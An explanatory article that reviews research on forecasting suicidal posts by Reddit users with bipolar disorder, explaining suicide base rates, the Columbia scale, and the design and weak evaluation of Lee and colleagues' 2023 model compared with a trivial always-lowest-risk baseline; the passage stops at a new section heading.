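# Predicting suicide risk from the social media posts of people with bipolar disorder

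## What is being predicted, and for whom?

Bipolar disorder is a mood disorder with episodes of depression and of mania or its milder form, hypomania. People who have it die by suicide at roughly twenty times the rate of the general population. In recent years, researchers have trained machine-learning models, which learn patterns from examples, to forecast suicidal thoughts or acts in the later social media posts of people who say they have the disorder, based on their past posts. Lee and colleagues (2023) made the first such forecast for this group. The usefulness of these forecasts depends a good deal on what researchers count as suicidal and how often that outcome occurs anyway.

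Readers who are in distress or thinking about suicide should contact their local emergency services or a crisis line.

### Bipolar disorder and its episodes

Between 1 and 2% of people have a bipolar disorder at some time in their lives (Rimmington, Lumme and colleagues, 2026, *Time Trends in Excess Mortality Among Individuals With Bipolar Disorder in Finland*). The disorder's episodes recur, with remission between them. In an episode of depression, low mood or loss of interest lasts two weeks or more, along with symptoms such as broken sleep, exhaustion, guilt and hopelessness. Mania is a period, usually of at least a week, of abnormally high or irritable mood and raised energy. A person in mania may hardly sleep, talk and think very fast, and take risks they would normally avoid. The episode can severely disrupt their work or lead to a hospital stay. Hypomania involves the same kinds of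 symptoms for at least four days. Other people notice the change, but the disruption is less severe.

Psychiatrists diagnose bipolar I disorder in someone who has had at least one manic episode. Bipolar II disorder requires at least one hypomanic and one depressive episode, and no manic episodes. Hypomania is milder than mania, but Tondo and Baldessarini (2024), in *Prevention of suicidal behavior with lithium treatment*, report that the risk of suicide was about the same in both types among the patients whose records they examined.

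Symptoms of depression and mania can also occur together, so that a person is agitated, sleepless and despairing. Clinicians call this a mixed state, though its definition has changed. *The influence of depressive and manic symptoms on suicidal ideation* (Macellaro, Cafaro and colleagues, 2025) explains that the older American diagnostic manual, DSM-4, required a full manic and a full depressive episode at the same time. Its successor, DSM-5, lets a clinician add "with mixed features" to an episode when only some symptoms of the opposite kind are present, while the World Health Organization's ICD-11 keeps mixed episodes as a separate category.

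Suicide risk varies closely with these episodes. For *Incidence and Predictors of Suicide Attempts in Bipolar I and II Disorders*, Pallaskorpi, Suominen and colleagues (2020) followed Finnish patients for up to five years and recorded the phase of illness in which each suicide attempt occurred. They counted 765 attempts per 1,000 person-years in mixed states and 354 in depression (a person-year is one person followed for one year). Those rates are over 120 times and almost 60 times the rate in euthymia, the periods without an episode, which works out at about 6 per 1,000. The study had data on attempts for 177 people, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the differences are very large. Since an episode can set in within days, a person's risk can go from low to high from one week to the next. The researchers suggest that asking when a patient is at risk may be more useful than asking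 who is at risk.

Depression accounts for most of the risk, but researchers still dispute whether a mixture of depressive and manic symptoms adds danger of its own. Macellaro and colleagues analysed 14,213 clinic visits by 903 people. The odds of suicidal thoughts were about 22 times as high in depression as in euthymia, and about 29 times as high in mania or hypomania with mixed features. But when the researchers replaced these categories with continuous severity scores, only the severity of depression predicted suicidal thoughts.

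Among patients with mood disorders, suicide risk falls with time since discharge from a psychiatric hospital. *Suicides in Mood Disorders in Psychiatric Settings in Nordic National Register–Based Studies* (Isometsä, 2020) reports that these patients died by suicide at more than 100 times the general population's rate in the first weeks after discharge, and at about five times the general rate five years after their last hospital stay.

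### From suicidal thoughts to attempts

Suicidality ranges from suicidal thoughts through preparation to attempts. Death by suicide is a separate and much rarer outcome. In the study by Macellaro and colleagues, 61% of people had suicidal thoughts at one or more visits, although the researchers used a low threshold that included feeling that life is empty or not worth living. *Prevalence of suicide attempts in bipolar disorder* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2019) pooled 79 studies and estimated that about a third of people with bipolar disorder attempt suicide at some point.

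The most widely used way of grading this range is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS, a structured interview first designed for clinical trials. The PhenX Toolkit's *Classification of Suicidal Ideation and Suicidal Behavior* sets out its text. It grades thoughts on five levels:

1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up;
2. active thoughts of ending one's life, without any thought of how;
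3. active thoughts that include a possible method, but no intention of acting;
4. active thoughts with some intention of acting, but no specific plan;
5. a plan, at least partly worked out, with some intention of carrying it out.

Behaviour is divided into categories instead of levels. Preparatory acts are steps towards an attempt that go beyond words or thoughts. In an aborted attempt, the person begins to act but stops themselves, and in an interrupted attempt, someone or something else stops them. An actual attempt is a potentially harmful act done with at least some wish to die, even if it causes no injury. Self-injury without any wish to die is a separate category.

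There is some evidence that the grading helps predict suicide attempts. Posner, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, found that adolescents whose worst past thoughts had included intent later attempted suicide at about four times the rate that current suicidal thoughts or general depression ratings would indicate. Agreement between interviewers is less certain. A letter in response, *Initial Validity and Reliability Data on the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, called the published data on agreement limited and inconsistent.

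Much of the scale depends on intent, which the interviewer establishes by asking whether the person wanted to die, even a little. Someone who grades a social media post has only the words. The result is posted suicidality, meaning suicidality as readers judge it from a post. It can overstate the writer's suicidal thoughts or behavior, because people joke, quote lyrics and describe old crises. It can also understate them, because many people in danger post nothing about it.

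### Detecting and forecasting

A detection model estimates whether an existing post expresses suicidality. A forecasting model uses posts from an observation window, such as the past few months, to estimate whether suicidality will appear during a future forecast window. Detection could help a moderator find a worrying message sooner, but only forecasting could, in principle, give warning before one is posted.

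Forecasting is harder, and its accuracy is easier to overrate. Someone who wrote about suicidal thoughts last week is more likely than most to do so next week, so a model can score fairly well by predicting no change. To be useful, a forecast has to predict changes, such as a mixed episode after a stable month.

Research on language and bipolar disorder had mostly aimed at diagnosis rather than predicting suicide risk. *Natural Language Processing Methods and Bipolar Disorder* (Harvey, Lobban and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 35 studies that applied computer analysis of text to the disorder. Of the 25 that aimed at prediction or classification, 21 tried to distinguish people with bipolar disorder, or their posts, from controls or from people with other conditions. A correct diagnosis does not show whether the person will be suicidal next month.

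### How often suicide and attempts occur

Any forecast has to improve on the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the group over a stated period. *Risk profiles before suicide mortality in patients with bipolar disorder* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest sources of data on suicide deaths in this group. It used national records to follow 45,211 patients in Taiwan to the end of 2021, and 1,370 of them died by suicide. The overall rate was 165 per 100,000 person-years. It was highest in people under 30, at 265, and fell with each older age group to 85 in those aged 60 and over. The patients died by suicide 20.9 times as often as would be expected from rates in Taiwan's general population. For those under 30, the multiple was 47.

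Other estimates range from slightly lower to more than twice as high. Tondo and Baldessarini report 150 deaths by suicide per 100,000 person-years among 843 patients in Sardinia. Their pooled figure from 28 studies, for patients not taking lithium, a long-established mood stabiliser, is 390. Lithium may well explain some of the gap, but it should not be credited with all of it, because the studies also differ in country, decade and severity of illness. Tondo and Baldessarini also combined 13 randomised trials and found that the odds of a suicide or an attempt were about half as high with lithium as with placebo or another drug. Most of those trials had not set out to measure suicidal behaviour and recorded it only as an adverse event.

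Estimates of suicide risk depend at least as much on who is counted. Lin and colleagues included only people who had been in hospital, who tend to be more severely ill. Cohorts that start at discharge include the weeks when risk is highest. Wider diagnosis lowers the estimates. Rimmington and colleagues found that the share of Finnish women with a recorded diagnosis rose from 0.23% in 2000 to 1.35% in 2023, and the share of men from 0.21% to 0.95%. This increase probably brought in many people with milder illness.

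Estimates for attempts vary even more. In Sardinia, 1.26% of patients attempted suicide each year. Dong and colleagues estimate 15% for a single year, based on three studies. Pallaskorpi and colleagues recorded 90 attempts among Finnish patients in 718 person-years, or about 12.5 per 100 person-years, though one person may have made several attempts. The Sardinian figure comes from outpatients' medical records, which can easily miss minor attempts, whereas the Finnish researchers followed people closely through their episodes. Studies that ask people about their past depend on what they remember.

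Attempts are also an imperfect stand-in for deaths. Tondo and Baldessarini estimate that there are about nine attempts for each death by suicide among people with bipolar disorder, compared with about thirty in the general population. A model that predicted attempts well could still be poor at predicting deaths.

These rates are annual, but forecast windows are usually much shorter. If the Taiwanese deaths were spread evenly over time, about 14 patients in 100,000 would die by suicide each month. At the Sardinian rate, only one patient in 1,000 would attempt suicide in a month. Suicidal thoughts are far more common (Macellaro and colleagues recorded them at 17% of visits). This is a practical reason to forecast suicidal posts, since there are enough of them to learn from. None of the cohorts consists of people who announce a diagnosis on social media, so the rates don't apply directly to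 that group.

### Do 10 to 20% of patients die by suicide?

Cohort studies put the share of people with bipolar disorder who die by suicide below the 10 to 20% that papers in this field often state in their openings and that Harvey and colleagues repeat. In the Nordic registers that Isometsä reviewed, 4 to 8% of patients had died by suicide over long follow-up, compared with an early estimate of 19% for major mood disorders. The longest of those studies followed Danish patients for up to 36 years after their first contact with psychiatric services, and 7.8% of the men and 4.8% of the women died by suicide. *Completed suicide in bipolar i patients after their first hospitalisation* (Nieto, Palau and colleagues, 2021) found that 9 of 254 patients in Spain, or 3.5%, died by suicide over an average of 13 years.

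Suicide statistics are easy to misread, partly because their denominators differ. In the Taiwanese cohort, 3% of patients died by suicide, but suicide accounted for 12% of deaths, since 11,246 of the 45,211 patients had died. Epidemiologists call the share of patients case fatality and the share of deaths proportionate mortality. A reader who mistakes the second for the first would overestimate the risk in this cohort fourfold. Suicide's share of deaths tends to be high while a cohort is young, because few members have died of anything else.

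The higher figures apply to some groups of patients. *Suicide Risk in Bipolar Disorder* (Dome, Rihmer and Gonda, 2019) gives "up to 20%" for people who were mostly untreated. Dong and colleagues cite 15 to 20% for patients who have already attempted suicide, and in the Danish registers the figure for men with an earlier attempt was 17%. For people with the diagnosis as a whole, 10 to 20% is too high. The 3% from Taiwan is too low as a lifetime figure, because follow-up always stops before some patients have died. About 4 to 8% is better supported, but even that range comes largely from people ill enough to need a hospital, in decades when suicide was more common than now.

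### How to measure a forecast

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people and flags 250 of them as at risk, and 100 of the 1,000 go on to have the outcome.

| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Both measures group people by what happened to them later, which nobody knows on the day of the forecast.

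A patient or clinician who has a result needs to know how likely the outcome is, given that result. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, here 70 of 250, or 28%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not, here 720 of 750, or 96%. Both values change with the base rate, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

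Most tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a person is flagged. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. Pairing each of the 100 people who have the outcome with each of the 900 who do not gives 90,000 pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the person with the outcome has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

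A tool can rank people well by risk and still give badly wrong probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a tool assigns a 10% risk to each of 200 people, about 20 of them should have the outcome. If a well-calibrated tool's predicted risks were all halved, its AUC would not change, but the predictions would be half the observed rates.

### Why researchers turned to posts

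Harvey and colleagues point out that clinicians see their patients rarely and in a setting that shapes what patients tell them. For what happens between appointments, clinicians depend on memory. Even in the research network that supplied Macellaro and colleagues' data, which assessed patients at least monthly, the depression scale covered only the previous seven days and the mania scale the previous three. A short mixed episode could begin and end between visits without either scale covering it. Social media posts are dated and written without a clinician's prompting, many of them at the time of the events they describe.

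Predictions based on posts might also cover people outside care. Harvey and colleagues put the average time to a diagnosis of bipolar disorder at nine years, and the review *Epidemiology of suicide* reports that half of the lifetime risk of suicidal behaviour falls within the first two or three years of illness. For many people, then, the period of highest risk comes before diagnosis.

Absence from care is only part of the problem. In every age group that Lin and colleagues studied, most of the patients who died by suicide had made at least one outpatient visit in the three months before their deaths. All of them had been in hospital at some point, so they were better known to services than most. The case for reaching undiagnosed people also has a weakness. Researchers find their subjects by looking for users who say they have bipolar disorder, and they use that statement as a proxy label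 for an assessed diagnosis. A model built this way learns mainly from people who already know or believe they have the disorder, and its training data includes few people whose symptoms are still unexplained.

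## How does a model turn past posts into a forecast?

Researchers forecast suicidal posts for users of mental health forums in general before anyone tried it for people with bipolar disorder. In *Discovering Shifts to Suicidal Ideation from Mental Health Content in Social Media*, De Choudhury, Kiciman and colleagues (2016) studied Reddit, where users write under pseudonyms in topic forums called subreddits. They collected posts and comments from 14 mental health forums, including one for bipolar disorder, between February and November 2014. They then tried to predict which users would later post in r/SuicideWatch, a heavily moderated peer-support forum for people with suicidal thoughts.

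The researchers divided the nine months into two periods. Of the people who posted in the mental health forums but not in r/SuicideWatch during the first six months, 440 posted in r/SuicideWatch during the next three. The researchers compared them with 440 people drawn at random from the 28,831 who did not post there in either period. They described each person by the words and word pairs they used, their grammar and pronouns, and the replies they received. They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and converts the total into a probability. People who later posted in r/SuicideWatch used the first person singular more, and wrote fewer but longer posts. In a test on 176 people held back from the fitting, the model correctly identified 68 of the 88 who went on to post in r/SuicideWatch and 73 of the 88 who did not, with an AUC of 0.87.

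That result came from two groups of equal size, but only about 1.5% of the full population went on to post in r/SuicideWatch. If the same error rates held for everyone, the model would flag about 5,250 people, and 340 of them, or one in fifteen, would later post there. A separate analysis of single words and word pairs found that "suicide" was among the strongest signs of a later post, so some of these people had already begun to write about it. "Shirt" was also in the top 70, probably by chance, since the analysis tested 11,278 terms. De Choudhury and colleagues caution that their findings do not directly imply that anyone was at risk of suicide or acted on their thoughts.

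*Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) extends this approach to each user's full posting history and to what other people wrote around them. But its 500 comparison users had never taken part in mental health conversations, so a model could separate the groups partly by whether they discuss mental health.

Word counts ignore the order in which posts were written. Someone who wrote cheerfully in March and despairingly in June has the same totals as someone who wrote the same posts in the reverse order. The order matters a great deal for people with bipolar disorder, whose risk can change within days. *Towards Suicide Prevention from Bipolar Disorder with Temporal Symptom-Aware Multitask Learning* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that uses both the order of the posts and the time between them.

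### Whose posts the model learned from

Lee and colleagues collected posts from January 2008 to September 2021 from r/bipolar, r/BipolarReddit and r/BipolarSOs, which is for partners of people with the disorder. They kept only writers who reported that a professional had diagnosed them, and left out posts about the symptoms of relatives or friends. This gave them 7,592 posts by 818 people, about nine each on average. Of these people, 501 said they had bipolar II disorder, 224 said they had bipolar I, and 93 reported a form that did not necessarily meet all the criteria. Nobody checked these diagnoses against medical records, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some writers may have misunderstood their diagnosis or lied about it.

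The researchers removed identifying details, put the text in lower case and reduced words to their dictionary forms. They also deleted stop words, very common words that reveal little about a text's topic, but do not specify which ones. Many standard lists of stop words include "not", and without it a denial of suicidal thoughts can look like an admission.

Lee and colleagues did not ask the users for consent. Their university exempted the research from ethical review, an exemption that covers public data and data that do not directly identify anyone. Other researchers can apply for the dataset but must have ethical approval from their own institutions.

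### How people graded the posts

Four researchers with knowledge of psychology, supervised by a psychiatrist, graded the suicidality of every post at one of four levels based on the Columbia scale. The model learned from these grades, which were treated as the correct answers.

| Level | What places a post there | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | No sign of risk, or only a risk factor such as divorce, chronic illness or the suicide of a loved one | 6,302 (83%) |
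| Ideation | Any mention of wanting to end one's life | 918 (12%) |
| Behaviour | Self-injury, or planning an attempt | 266 (3.5%) |
| Attempt | A deliberate act that could lead to death, a will, or a letter asking for help after an attempt | 106 (1.4%) |

The lowest level combines "no risk" and "indicator", which were separate levels in earlier datasets. Lee and colleagues merged them because people with bipolar disorder are already at higher risk than the general population. A forecast of the lowest level therefore does not mean that the person is safe. The third level also differs from the Columbia scale, which does not count a plan, or self-injury without any wish to die, as suicidal behaviour.

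The annotators also recorded the most prominent mood in each post. They labelled 48% of posts as depressed, 13% as manic, 11% as anxious, 7% as irritable and 7% as in remission, with the rest under "other". They gave 1,747 posts a second label for physical complaints (such as insomnia or loss of appetite), psychosis (such as delusions or hallucinations), or both. Because each post has only one mood label, the annotators could not mark a post as both manic and depressed, even though suicide attempts are most frequent in mixed states.

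When the annotators disagreed about a post, they discussed it until they settled on a label. To check the results, two psychiatrists graded 212 randomly chosen posts by 25 users.

| Agreement | Suicidality | Mood | Physical complaints and psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two psychiatrists (κ) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Annotators and first psychiatrist (κ) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Annotators and second psychiatrist (κ) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
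| All three together (α) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much two readers agree beyond chance, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha (α) does the same for any number of readers. The correction for chance matters when one label dominates. Two people who assigned suicidality levels at random, in the proportions found in this dataset, would agree on about 70% of posts. If the psychiatrists' sample had the same proportions, a kappa of 0.77 would mean agreement on about 93% of posts.

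This is good agreement overall, but it is weak evidence of agreement on the most serious posts, because a random sample of 212 posts would contain only about three at the attempt level.

### From posts to sequences

Lee and colleagues turned the graded posts into forecasting problems by using six months of a person's posts as the observation window and the following month as the forecast window. The correct answer was the highest level of suicidality in the person's posts that month. They dropped any observation window with fewer than three posts.

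Suppose someone posted in January, March and June, and then twice in July, once about work and once about wanting to die. The model would read the first three posts, and the correct forecast would be "ideation". The researchers slid both windows forward through each person's posts and repeated the procedure, which produced 5,961 sequences. The correct forecast was the lowest level for 5,056 of them, ideation for 591, behaviour for 215 and an attempt for 99.

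Those 99 sequences come from fewer than 99 people, because one person can supply several. Neighbouring windows also overlap. In the paper's example, two sequences from the same person share four posts. The dataset therefore contains less independent evidence than the total of 5,961 suggests.

Using the highest level also makes the answer depend on how often people post. Someone who posts every day has about thirty chances a month to reach a higher level, compared with one for someone who posts once. People may post nothing for a month because they have recovered, gone into hospital, lost interest in Reddit or died. Such a month has no highest level, and Lee and colleagues do not say how they treated it.

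In a separate survival analysis, the researchers treated 180 days without a post as the end of a user's "survival". Survival was lowest among people with bipolar II, and the researchers took this to match clinical findings of higher suicidality in that group. But the analysis measures how long people keep posting on the forums, so it is not evidence about suicide.

They also compared the sequences that led to the lowest level with all the others. People who were about to post suicidal content had posted it before much more often, and had written more depressed posts and fewer manic ones. The paper's text reports more irritability before suicidal months, but the figures in its table suggest less.

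To choose the window lengths, Lee and colleagues tested one, three, six and twelve months for each. Longer observation windows improved the forecasts up to six months but no further, and longer forecast windows made them worse. The researchers attribute this to the rapid mood changes of bipolar disorder, which is plausible, but a longer forecast window also changes the problem by leaving more time for a severe post to appear.

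### From words to numbers

The model's first component is Sentence-BERT, a language model that other researchers had already trained. It computes a list of numbers for each word or part of a word, taking account of the surrounding words, then averages the lists for a post into a single list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. Posts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, even if they share few words. A model could hardly learn this much about language from 7,592 posts, so it makes sense to start with one trained on far more text.

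An embedding describes a post on its own. To place each post in context, the model passes the embeddings through a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. At each post, the LSTM calculates how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new post to add. Training adjusts these calculations to improve the forecasts.

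One LSTM processes the posts from oldest to newest, and another processes them from newest to oldest. The model joins their outputs, so the numbers for each post reflect the posts before and after it. A post about three sleepless nights can therefore get different numbers depending on whether the next post is despairing or describes a return to normal. All the posts come from before the forecast month, so the backward pass uses no information from the period being predicted.

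### Discounting older posts

The model next combines the posts into a single summary. Lee and colleagues use attention, a weighted average whose weights the model calculates from the posts. They also discount older posts, because a simple average would give a post from six months ago as much influence as yesterday's.

Models of medical records had already used such discounts. *ConCare* (2019) describes earlier systems that reduced the influence of past visits at a fixed rate, and one that learned separate rates for different diseases. A fixed rate can be a poor fit for chronic illness. *Time-aware Heterogeneous Graph Transformer with Adaptive Attention Merging for Health Event Prediction* (2024) gives the example of a patient with similar diagnoses at two widely spaced visits. If the disease has not worsened between them, the older record is still informative. This is a reason to learn the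 rate from data, as Lee and colleagues do.

In Lee and colleagues' formula, the model multiplies the numbers for each post by sigmoid(θ − μΔ), where Δ is the post's age, θ sets how much a new post counts, and μ sets how fast its influence fades. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts any number x into one between 0 and 1. The model learns θ and μ during training. Lee and colleagues intend θ to depend on the symptom, so that a new post about psychosis, for instance, could count more than a new post about anxiety.

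With invented values of θ = 2 and μ = 0.5 per month, the factor changes with age as follows.

| Age of post (months) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ − μΔ | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Factor | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

If μ were zero, age would make no difference, and if it were negative, older posts would count for more.

To calculate each post's weight in the average, the model converts the discounted post into a score between −1 and 1, takes the exponential of that score and divides it by the total for all posts, so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose a sequence has three posts, aged zero, three and six months, and each would score 1 before the discount and the conversion to the −1 to 1 range. Their final weights are 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. The oldest post's weight is almost two-thirds of the newest post's, even though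 its discount factor is less than a third as large.

The limits on the score also prevent any post from having more than about 7.4 times the weight of another. In a sequence of thirty posts, one alarming post could receive at most about a fifth of the total weight.

The researchers measure a post's age from the newest post in the window, not from the date of the forecast. The newest post therefore has an age of zero and gets the same discount factor whether the person wrote it yesterday or four months ago. As a result, the discount reflects the spacing between posts but not how long ago the person last posted.

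In the team's public code repository, DSAIL-SKKU's *Temporal Symptom Aware Multitask Learning KDD23*, the factor instead rises with a post's age. The code measures age in seconds, so almost every post except the newest gets a factor close to the maximum. It also applies the same two learned numbers to every post, whatever its symptoms. The published results may come from another version, but running this one does not test the discount described in the paper.

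Lee and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use the attention weights to understand a forecast. In their example of two overlapping sequences from one person, the model gave high weights to irritable and depressed posts when it forecast higher suicidality, and to a manic post when it forecast lower suicidality. The weights can show which parts of a sequence contributed most to the summary, but they are harder to interpret than they seem because the LSTMs have already mixed information from neighbouring posts into each post's representation. A high weight also can't show that a symptom caused the later suicidality.

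### Teaching the model that the levels are in order

Two more layers of the network turn the summary into a probability for each of the four levels. During training, a loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the correct answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

The usual approach gives the correct level a target of 1 and the others a target of 0. If the true level is "behaviour", a forecast of "ideation" is then as wrong as a forecast of "indicator", although it is much closer. Lee and colleagues use soft labels instead, which give some credit to nearby levels. To calculate them, take e^(−α × distance) for each level, where distance is the number of steps from the true level, and divide by the total over all four levels. The penalty α controls how quickly the credit falls. (*Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (2024) gives the formula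 in this form, and the released code uses it. The version that Lee and colleagues print has errors.)

Take a penalty of 1 and a true level of "behaviour", the third of the four:

| Level | Distance | e^(−distance) | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Ideation | 1 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Behaviour | 0 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Attempt | 1 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

One wrong forecast might give "ideation" a probability of 0.7 and every other level 0.1, while another gives "indicator" 0.7 and every other level 0.1. With ordinary labels, both have a loss of 2.30. With the soft labels, the loss is 1.92 for the first and 2.16 for the second, so training favors the forecast closer to the true level.

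The credit is symmetrical, so "ideation" and "attempt" receive the same amount when the true level is "behaviour". A clinician, however, might well consider underestimating the danger worse than overestimating it.

Soft labels also make the model's probabilities unsuitable as estimates of risk. Lee and colleagues chose a penalty of 1.8 after trying values from 0 to 3.8. With that penalty, a person whose true level is "indicator" gets a target of 0.84 for that level and 0.16 for the three higher levels combined. Even a model with enough information to predict every outcome correctly would learn to give this person a 16% chance of a higher level. Anyone using these probabilities as risk estimates would first have to check and correct their calibration.

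### Naming symptoms as a second task

Alongside the forecast, the model learns to identify the symptoms in each past post. It uses the post's embedding to calculate a separate probability for each of eight labels: depression, mania, anxiety, irritability, remission, no particular mood, physical complaints and psychosis. This approach, called multi-task learning, is meant to improve performance on related tasks by having them share some internal calculations. The symptom labels also give the model more to learn from, since there are thousands of labelled posts but only 905 sequences that led to anything above the lowest level.

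Training on one task can improve the other only through components they share. In the DSAIL-SKKU code, the embeddings are fixed before training, the symptom task has its own layer, and the forecast has its own LSTMs, attention and output layers. Training on symptoms therefore cannot improve the forecast's calculations, although it can affect when training stops. If the published model also adjusted Sentence-BERT during training, the tasks would have shared that component, but the paper does not report doing so. Whether it did affects how to interpret the reported advantage of multi-task learning, which is small.

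The model also needs a way to balance the two tasks, because their losses can differ in size and the larger could dominate. Lee and colleagues use a method from *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017), which concerned the analysis of images. It gives each task a learned uncertainty, σ, and minimises this total:

L(forecast)/(2σ₁²) + L(symptoms)/(2σ₂²) + log(σ₁σ₂)

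A larger σ reduces the weight of its task. The final term stops the model from shrinking the total by making both uncertainties very large. With this term included, the best value of σ² for each task equals that task's loss. If the forecasting loss were 1 and the symptom loss 0.25, for example, their weights would be 0.5 and 2, and each task would contribute 0.5 to the total. Researchers therefore don't have to find the weights by trial and error. However, the balance depends on how hard each task is for the model, so the forecast gets no special priority even though it is the task that matters for prevention.

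### Training and testing on different people

Lee and colleagues divided the data into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They kept all of a person's sequences in the same part. Otherwise, nearly identical sequences could have appeared in both training and testing, and the model could have scored well by memorising them. They also set aside a tenth of the training data to choose settings such as the size of the LSTM.

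Severe outcomes are rare, which makes training harder. A model that always forecast the lowest level would be right for 85% of sequences without learning anything about the rest. The researchers therefore used random oversampling, which repeats examples from the rarer levels in the training data. To make the levels equally common, each sequence that led to an attempt would have to appear about 51 times. Repetition gives those sequences more weight in training, but it adds no new people, and a model can end up memorising the few examples it has. It also tends to inflate the predicted probabilities of severe outcomes, which is another reason not to treat them as risks. The released code has oversampling switched off.

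The code forecasts the level with the highest probability. Suppose the model gives someone a probability of 0.40 for "indicator", 0.15 each for "ideation" and "behaviour", and 0.30 for "attempt". The forecast would be "indicator", the lowest level, even though the probabilities of the three higher levels add up to 0.60.

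## What do the model's reported scores show?

In most of the months the model had to forecast, the person's posts stayed at the lowest level of suicidality. A rule that forecasts the lowest level for everyone would therefore be right most of the time. Lee and colleagues do not report how well this rule would do, but it comes close to their model on the main measures and beats most of the rival models they tested.

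### Scores for two, three and four levels

The paper reports precision, recall and F1 for each model. For any one level, precision is the share of forecasts of that level that are correct, and recall is the share of that level's sequences that the model identifies. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. Lee and colleagues calculate each measure for every level and then average them, weighting each level by its number of sequences. Weighted recall equals accuracy, the share of all forecasts that are correct.

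The researchers also ran the test with fewer levels because the higher ones are rare. The three-level version combines behaviour and attempts, and the two-level version combines everything above the lowest level.

The researchers compared their model with five others designed for related problems, such as judging the suicidality of existing posts. SDM and SISMO process posts in order with LSTMs. C-CNN uses a convolutional network to detect short patterns in text. STATENet combines emotional cues with the timing of posts. UoS performed best in a 2022 competition on detecting mood changes from people's posts. The researchers trained two versions each of UoS and their own model, one that only forecasts suicide risk and one that also identifies symptoms.

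The last row of the table is a new calculation from the published class sizes.

| Model | Four levels: recall / F1 | Three levels: recall / F1 | Two levels: recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STATENet | 36.84 / 47.76 | 42.73 / 51.77 | 59.40 / 64.99 |
| SISMO | 64.66 / 68.71 | 59.85 / 65.18 | 52.15 / 58.21 |
| UoS, forecast only | 73.11 / 72.99 | 78.05 / 76.51 | 78.11 / 78.40 |
| UoS, with symptoms | 75.39 / 74.47 | 76.39 / 75.82 | 79.30 / 79.15 |
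| SDM | 73.87 / 73.20 | 80.45 / 78.95 | 80.18 / 77.34 |
| C-CNN | 83.67 / 78.44 | 80.37 / 76.17 | 83.12 / 77.19 |
| Lee and colleagues, forecast only | 84.50 / 81.62 | 84.07 / 79.40 | 83.54 / 81.59 |
| Lee and colleagues, with symptoms | 86.58 / 82.30 | 84.47 / 79.50 | 86.52 / 82.21 |
| Always "lowest" (computed here) | 84.82 / 77.85 | 84.82 / 77.85 | 84.82 / 77.85 |

### Comparison with always forecasting the lowest level

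The rule always forecasts the lowest level, which is correct for 5,056 of the 5,961 sequences, or 84.8%. Its recall for that level is 100% and its precision is 84.8%, which gives an F1 of 0.918. Its F1 for every other level is zero, so its weighted F1 is 0.848 × 0.918, or 77.9 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. Combining the higher levels doesn't change this result, because the lowest level stays the same size.

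On four levels, the full model is right 1.8 percentage points more often than the rule, or about 105 more correct forecasts out of 5,961. On three levels, it is right slightly less often, but this gap is too small to matter because the researchers averaged their scores over five test parts whose class sizes may have differed a little. The model's lead on F1 is clearer, at 4.4 points on both four and two levels and 1.6 points on three.

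None of the five competing models matches the rule's recall in any version of the test. In each version, only one has a higher F1 score than the rule: C-CNN with four levels, SDM with three and UoS with two. So when Lee and colleagues say that their model outperforms the state of the art, they are comparing it mostly with models that score below a rule that uses no posts.

A rival with a low weighted score may still be useful. Suppose a two-level tool caught half of the 905 sequences that led to a higher level and wrongly flagged a tenth of the rest. It would be right 83.9% of the time, less often than the rule, but it would find about 450 of those 905 sequences, while the rule finds none. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) warn in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the rarer an outcome is, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy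 by calling everyone low risk. They examined 32 measures and found that only F1 failed both of their main criteria. A model with wrong probabilities can get a better F1 than one with correct probabilities, and F1 doesn't properly account for the different consequences of a miss and a false alarm.

The paper also reports no comparison with a simple rule that forecasts each person's highest level next month to be the same as in their recent posts. This rule would be a useful comparison because past suicidal posts are a strong sign of later ones, and the researchers could have tested it because they had already graded the recent posts. Such omissions are common. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, found that about 77% of the literature on algorithms for monitoring mental wellbeing used comparisons that ignored the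 patient's usual state. For some measures of mood, guessing that each patient is at their own average explains over 80% of the variation.

### How many suicidal months did the model find?

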